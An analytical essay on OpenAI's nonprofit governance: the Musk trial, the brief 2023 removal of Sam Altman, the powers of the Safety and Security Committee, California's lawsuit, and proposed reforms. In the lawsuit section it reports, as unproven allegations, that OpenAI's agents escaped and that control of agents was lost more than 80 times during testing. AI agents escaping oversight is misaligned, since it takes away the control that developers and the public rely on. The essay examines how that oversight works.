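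OpenAI therefore won without a ruling on whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury "sidestepped questions at the heart of Musk's case" (Michigan Public, 2026). The result is a poor guide to how a similar claim by an attorney general would end. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many claims of this kind, so a deadline would be less of an obstacle.

The state's main difficulty would be its 2025 agreement not to object to the restructuring. But it agreed on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so the attorney general would have grounds to reopen the matter if OpenAI had hidden something important.

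Musk's lawsuit failed, but it produced much of what the public knows about the charity's board. Zico Kolter revealed in testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had made two formal requests for delay. The *OpenAI Report Card* also draws on trial documents about insiders' investments, including shares in the chip company Cerebras held by Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California.

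### The dismissal that lasted five days

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had no vote. The board removed him on November 17, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Investors also pressed for his return. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed, and he is still a director.

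No court or regulator had overruled the board. It could have refused to reinstate Altman, but it might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Any future attempt to replace OpenAI's management would face the same threat, especially now that the employees' shares are worth so much more. Delaying a model is a smaller step and gives fewer people a reason to revolt, which may be why the committee has been able to do it.

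The board also gave the public very little evidence for its decision. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. If she is right, the directors were trying to supervise Altman while he controlled much of the information they received.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) found the same weakness in the arrangements that followed. OpenAI's Preparedness team studied dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to send to management and the board. Management appointed the group's members, who rotated every year and had no protection against removal. To get the information it needed to challenge the chief executive, the board therefore relied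 on people he had chosen. OpenAI has since dissolved the Preparedness team, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted in good faith and within its powers, but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal.

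OpenAI announced Altman's return to the board on the same day. The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the old board's defeat. The findings may still be right, but outsiders can't check them without the evidence. Either way, the criticism that the old board acted without a full inquiry seems fair, and it is a good argument for giving a charity's board its own investigators.

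### OpenAI's record after a year

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI against 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements. It could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five, including staying in California and leaving the OpenAI Charter on its website. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, mostly because it had seen no sign otherwise. It judged three potentially broken, including the commitment to consider only the mission in safety decisions, and rated the other four partly kept, uncertain, or too early to judge. The coalition opposed the restructuring and is not neutral, but it was open about how much it could not see.

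| Concern in September 2026 | OpenAI's answer | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| The charity and the company have almost the same directors | Added Paul Christiano to the charity's board | Nine of the charity's 11 directors sit on both boards |
| A second director who serves only the charity was due by late October | Appointed Christiano on September 9 | Apparently met |
| The committee has no visible staff of its own | No public answer | No sign of any |
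| Nobody outside knows what counts as "safety and security" | No published definition | Still unclear |
| The committee's role before the Hugging Face break-in is unknown | Said the committee would oversee the investigation | Still unknown |
| The first annual report on the mission was due soon | No public answer | No sign of it |

The second director, Christiano, is the clearest improvement. The OpenAI Foundation presents him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. When he joined, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that only wanted to look careful would probably have chosen someone less blunt.

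The memorandum's wording leaves some doubt about whether his appointment was what California intended. It required "at least one current NFP [not-for-profit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the charity's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director at the time of signing, OpenAI should have moved one of the existing directors off the company's board. It added a new person instead, so the number of directors on both boards did not fall. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is harsh on OpenAI, still counts the requirement as met.

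The overlap between the two boards is less serious when everybody agrees that a decision is about safety, because directors must then put the mission first on both. It matters more when people disagree about whether a decision is about safety. A director might treat faster training as a commercial decision on the company's board, and when the same director considered it on the charity's board, nobody with a different role would be there to object. Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

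Directors who serve on both boards may also outnumber the others on the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) named D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman among the committee's first members, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined a few weeks later. If all three are still on the committee, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano three to two.

The meaning of "safety and security" matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. California can fine OpenAI for breaking this framework, but the framework mostly covers models released to outsiders. OpenAI's older and stricter Preparedness Framework also covers internal use, and the committee may be the only body outside management that can make OpenAI follow it.

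The charity made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but those it has announced all seem to work on grants and general operations. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the charity a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. But the answer was odd, because he chairs a board that must be able to overrule the company on safety.

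OpenAI has not explained what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in. In September, OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents. The committee has the final say over releases, so it presumably approved Astra, which was released about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but there is no public account of what the committee asked for beforehand.

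The annual report could have answered some of these questions. The safety posts that OpenAI listed between October 7 and November 9 don't include one, and there was still no sign of one in early December. California's memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI might argue that it isn't late. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* also notes that a public benefit corporation's own board decides what its benefit report discloses.

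### California sues the charity

By the time OpenAI restructured, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had spent a year and a half investigating its plans. His office's statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), credits the investigation with winning concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets. Bonta had considerable leverage because OpenAI wanted his assurance that he would not object. He has had less since, and now relies mainly on regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. What is discussed in those meetings is not public.

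In mid-November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the charity and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. He accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and endangering the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

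Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not charity law, which was probably the easier route. To prove a nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public, but not that any director was disloyal to the mission. If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to make its testing safer. But the case may never reveal what the Safety and Security Committee knew, and any penalty the charity paid would come out of money meant for good causes.

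The complaint also casts doubt on how much the attorney general learns from his meetings. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to give his office "timely information about its operations". Yet he says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a state with subpoena powers can't get a full list of incidents, the charity's directors have good reason to check that their own list is complete.

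Other states are mostly looking at how OpenAI treats its users. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). These investigations could change how ChatGPT works for teenagers without affecting the charity's control of the company.

### How much should part-time directors do?

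One could reply that critics expect too much of a board whose members have other jobs. An airline's directors are not expected to inspect engines. On this view, the charity should choose good managers, set a policy on acceptable risk, and leave the engineering to people who understand it. A second safety department under the board could slow decisions and blur responsibility, because managers could blame the board's staff for problems that both had missed. Caputo, who favours more independence for safety teams, accepts that this independence would add friction and use resources that could go to developing useful products.

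This argument is persuasive about daily engineering. The committee had no reason to read agents' transcripts in June 2026, and the directors would probably have misinterpreted them. But a policy is not much use to a board that can't find out whether anyone follows it. Delaware's courts already expect more than a policy from the directors of ordinary companies. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court considered a case about an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead.

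By that standard, the committee would need a reliable way to hear about the first escaped agent, but it wouldn't have to catch every one. A company's shareholders can sue directors who have not set up such a reporting system. OpenAI's investors might be able to bring such a case against the company's board, but the public could not bring one against the charity's board.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that all of them "ultimately move to the beat of the market". The events of 2023 support her. The two formal delays are some evidence against her view, though OpenAI may have lost very little from them. If she is right, restructuring the board will do less than letting outsiders see and challenge its decisions.

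### Which changes would help most?

The committee most needs its own staff. Two or three people with access to incident files could tell it what management had left out, and the charity could hire them without a new law or anyone's permission. They could also use the charity's right to the company's help. Caputo would go further and protect safety staff inside the company by having the board approve their appointments, limiting dismissals, and setting aside money to pay them. That would make it safer for them to bring the board bad news.

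The charity also needs its own lawyers. A deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies signed the California memorandum on the charity's behalf. The company's chief compliance officer helps deliver the annual training that teaches directors on both boards how their duties differ. Sharing staff may be a sensible way to save money most of the time, but if the charity ever wanted to enforce its rights against the company, it would need advice from someone who didn't work there.

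More separate directors would help in a serious dispute. OpenAI could give the charity a majority who serve only on its board, six of 11, by moving four of the nine shared directors off the company's board. Those six would have no duty to the company's investors and could vote to replace its management. They would also hear less about the business, so the change would work poorly without staff to keep them informed. It would not remove the pressure that defeated the board in 2023.

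Outsiders would learn the most if the committee published its decisions, which would take little work. After each major release, the committee could say when it reviewed the model, whether it asked for changes, and roughly why. The Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings three weeks later, and a similar delay would protect most commercial secrets. Publication wouldn't force the committee to be strict, but it would give attorneys general a record to question, and the committee would be embarrassed to publish a year of approvals in which it had asked no questions.

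Evaluators can already take some disputes to the committee under the terms OpenAI announced in November. The committee could go further by hiring an evaluator itself and choosing what to investigate. The charity planned in March to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so even a continuous audit costing several million dollars would take less than 1% of that. An evaluator working for the committee would depend less on management's goodwill, though it would still have an incentive to please the committee. Hiring one would probably be the best way for part-time directors to get technical advice.

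A yearly review by the attorneys general would have legal force. California's attorney general is entitled to see the unpublished contract that sets out the committee's approval rights, and can go to court if OpenAI breaks the memorandum. But his office has few AI specialists, and he can hire experts at the charity's expense only to review certain major changes, such as a change of control. Extending that right to a yearly review would take a modest amendment, but OpenAI would have to agree. Attorneys general are also elected, and a successor might care less about OpenAI or have political reasons to target it.

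OpenAI's planned share listing makes some of this urgent. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to look at the charity's Class N shares. These would keep the charity in control even if it sold its whole 26% stake. This arrangement could be useful, since a charity that had sold most of its ordinary shares would gain less from a rushed release and could still stop one. But investors who own nearly all of the company may come to resent the charity's control and press the directors to give it up.

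Not For Private Gain noted in 2025 that the charity's right to dismiss the company's directors is not exclusive. The company should therefore state in its listing documents who else has that right and what powers the committee has. American companies generally have to file their most important contracts when they sell shares to the public, so the listing may make the committee's contract public. But by then investors will be about to buy, and the terms will be much harder to change.
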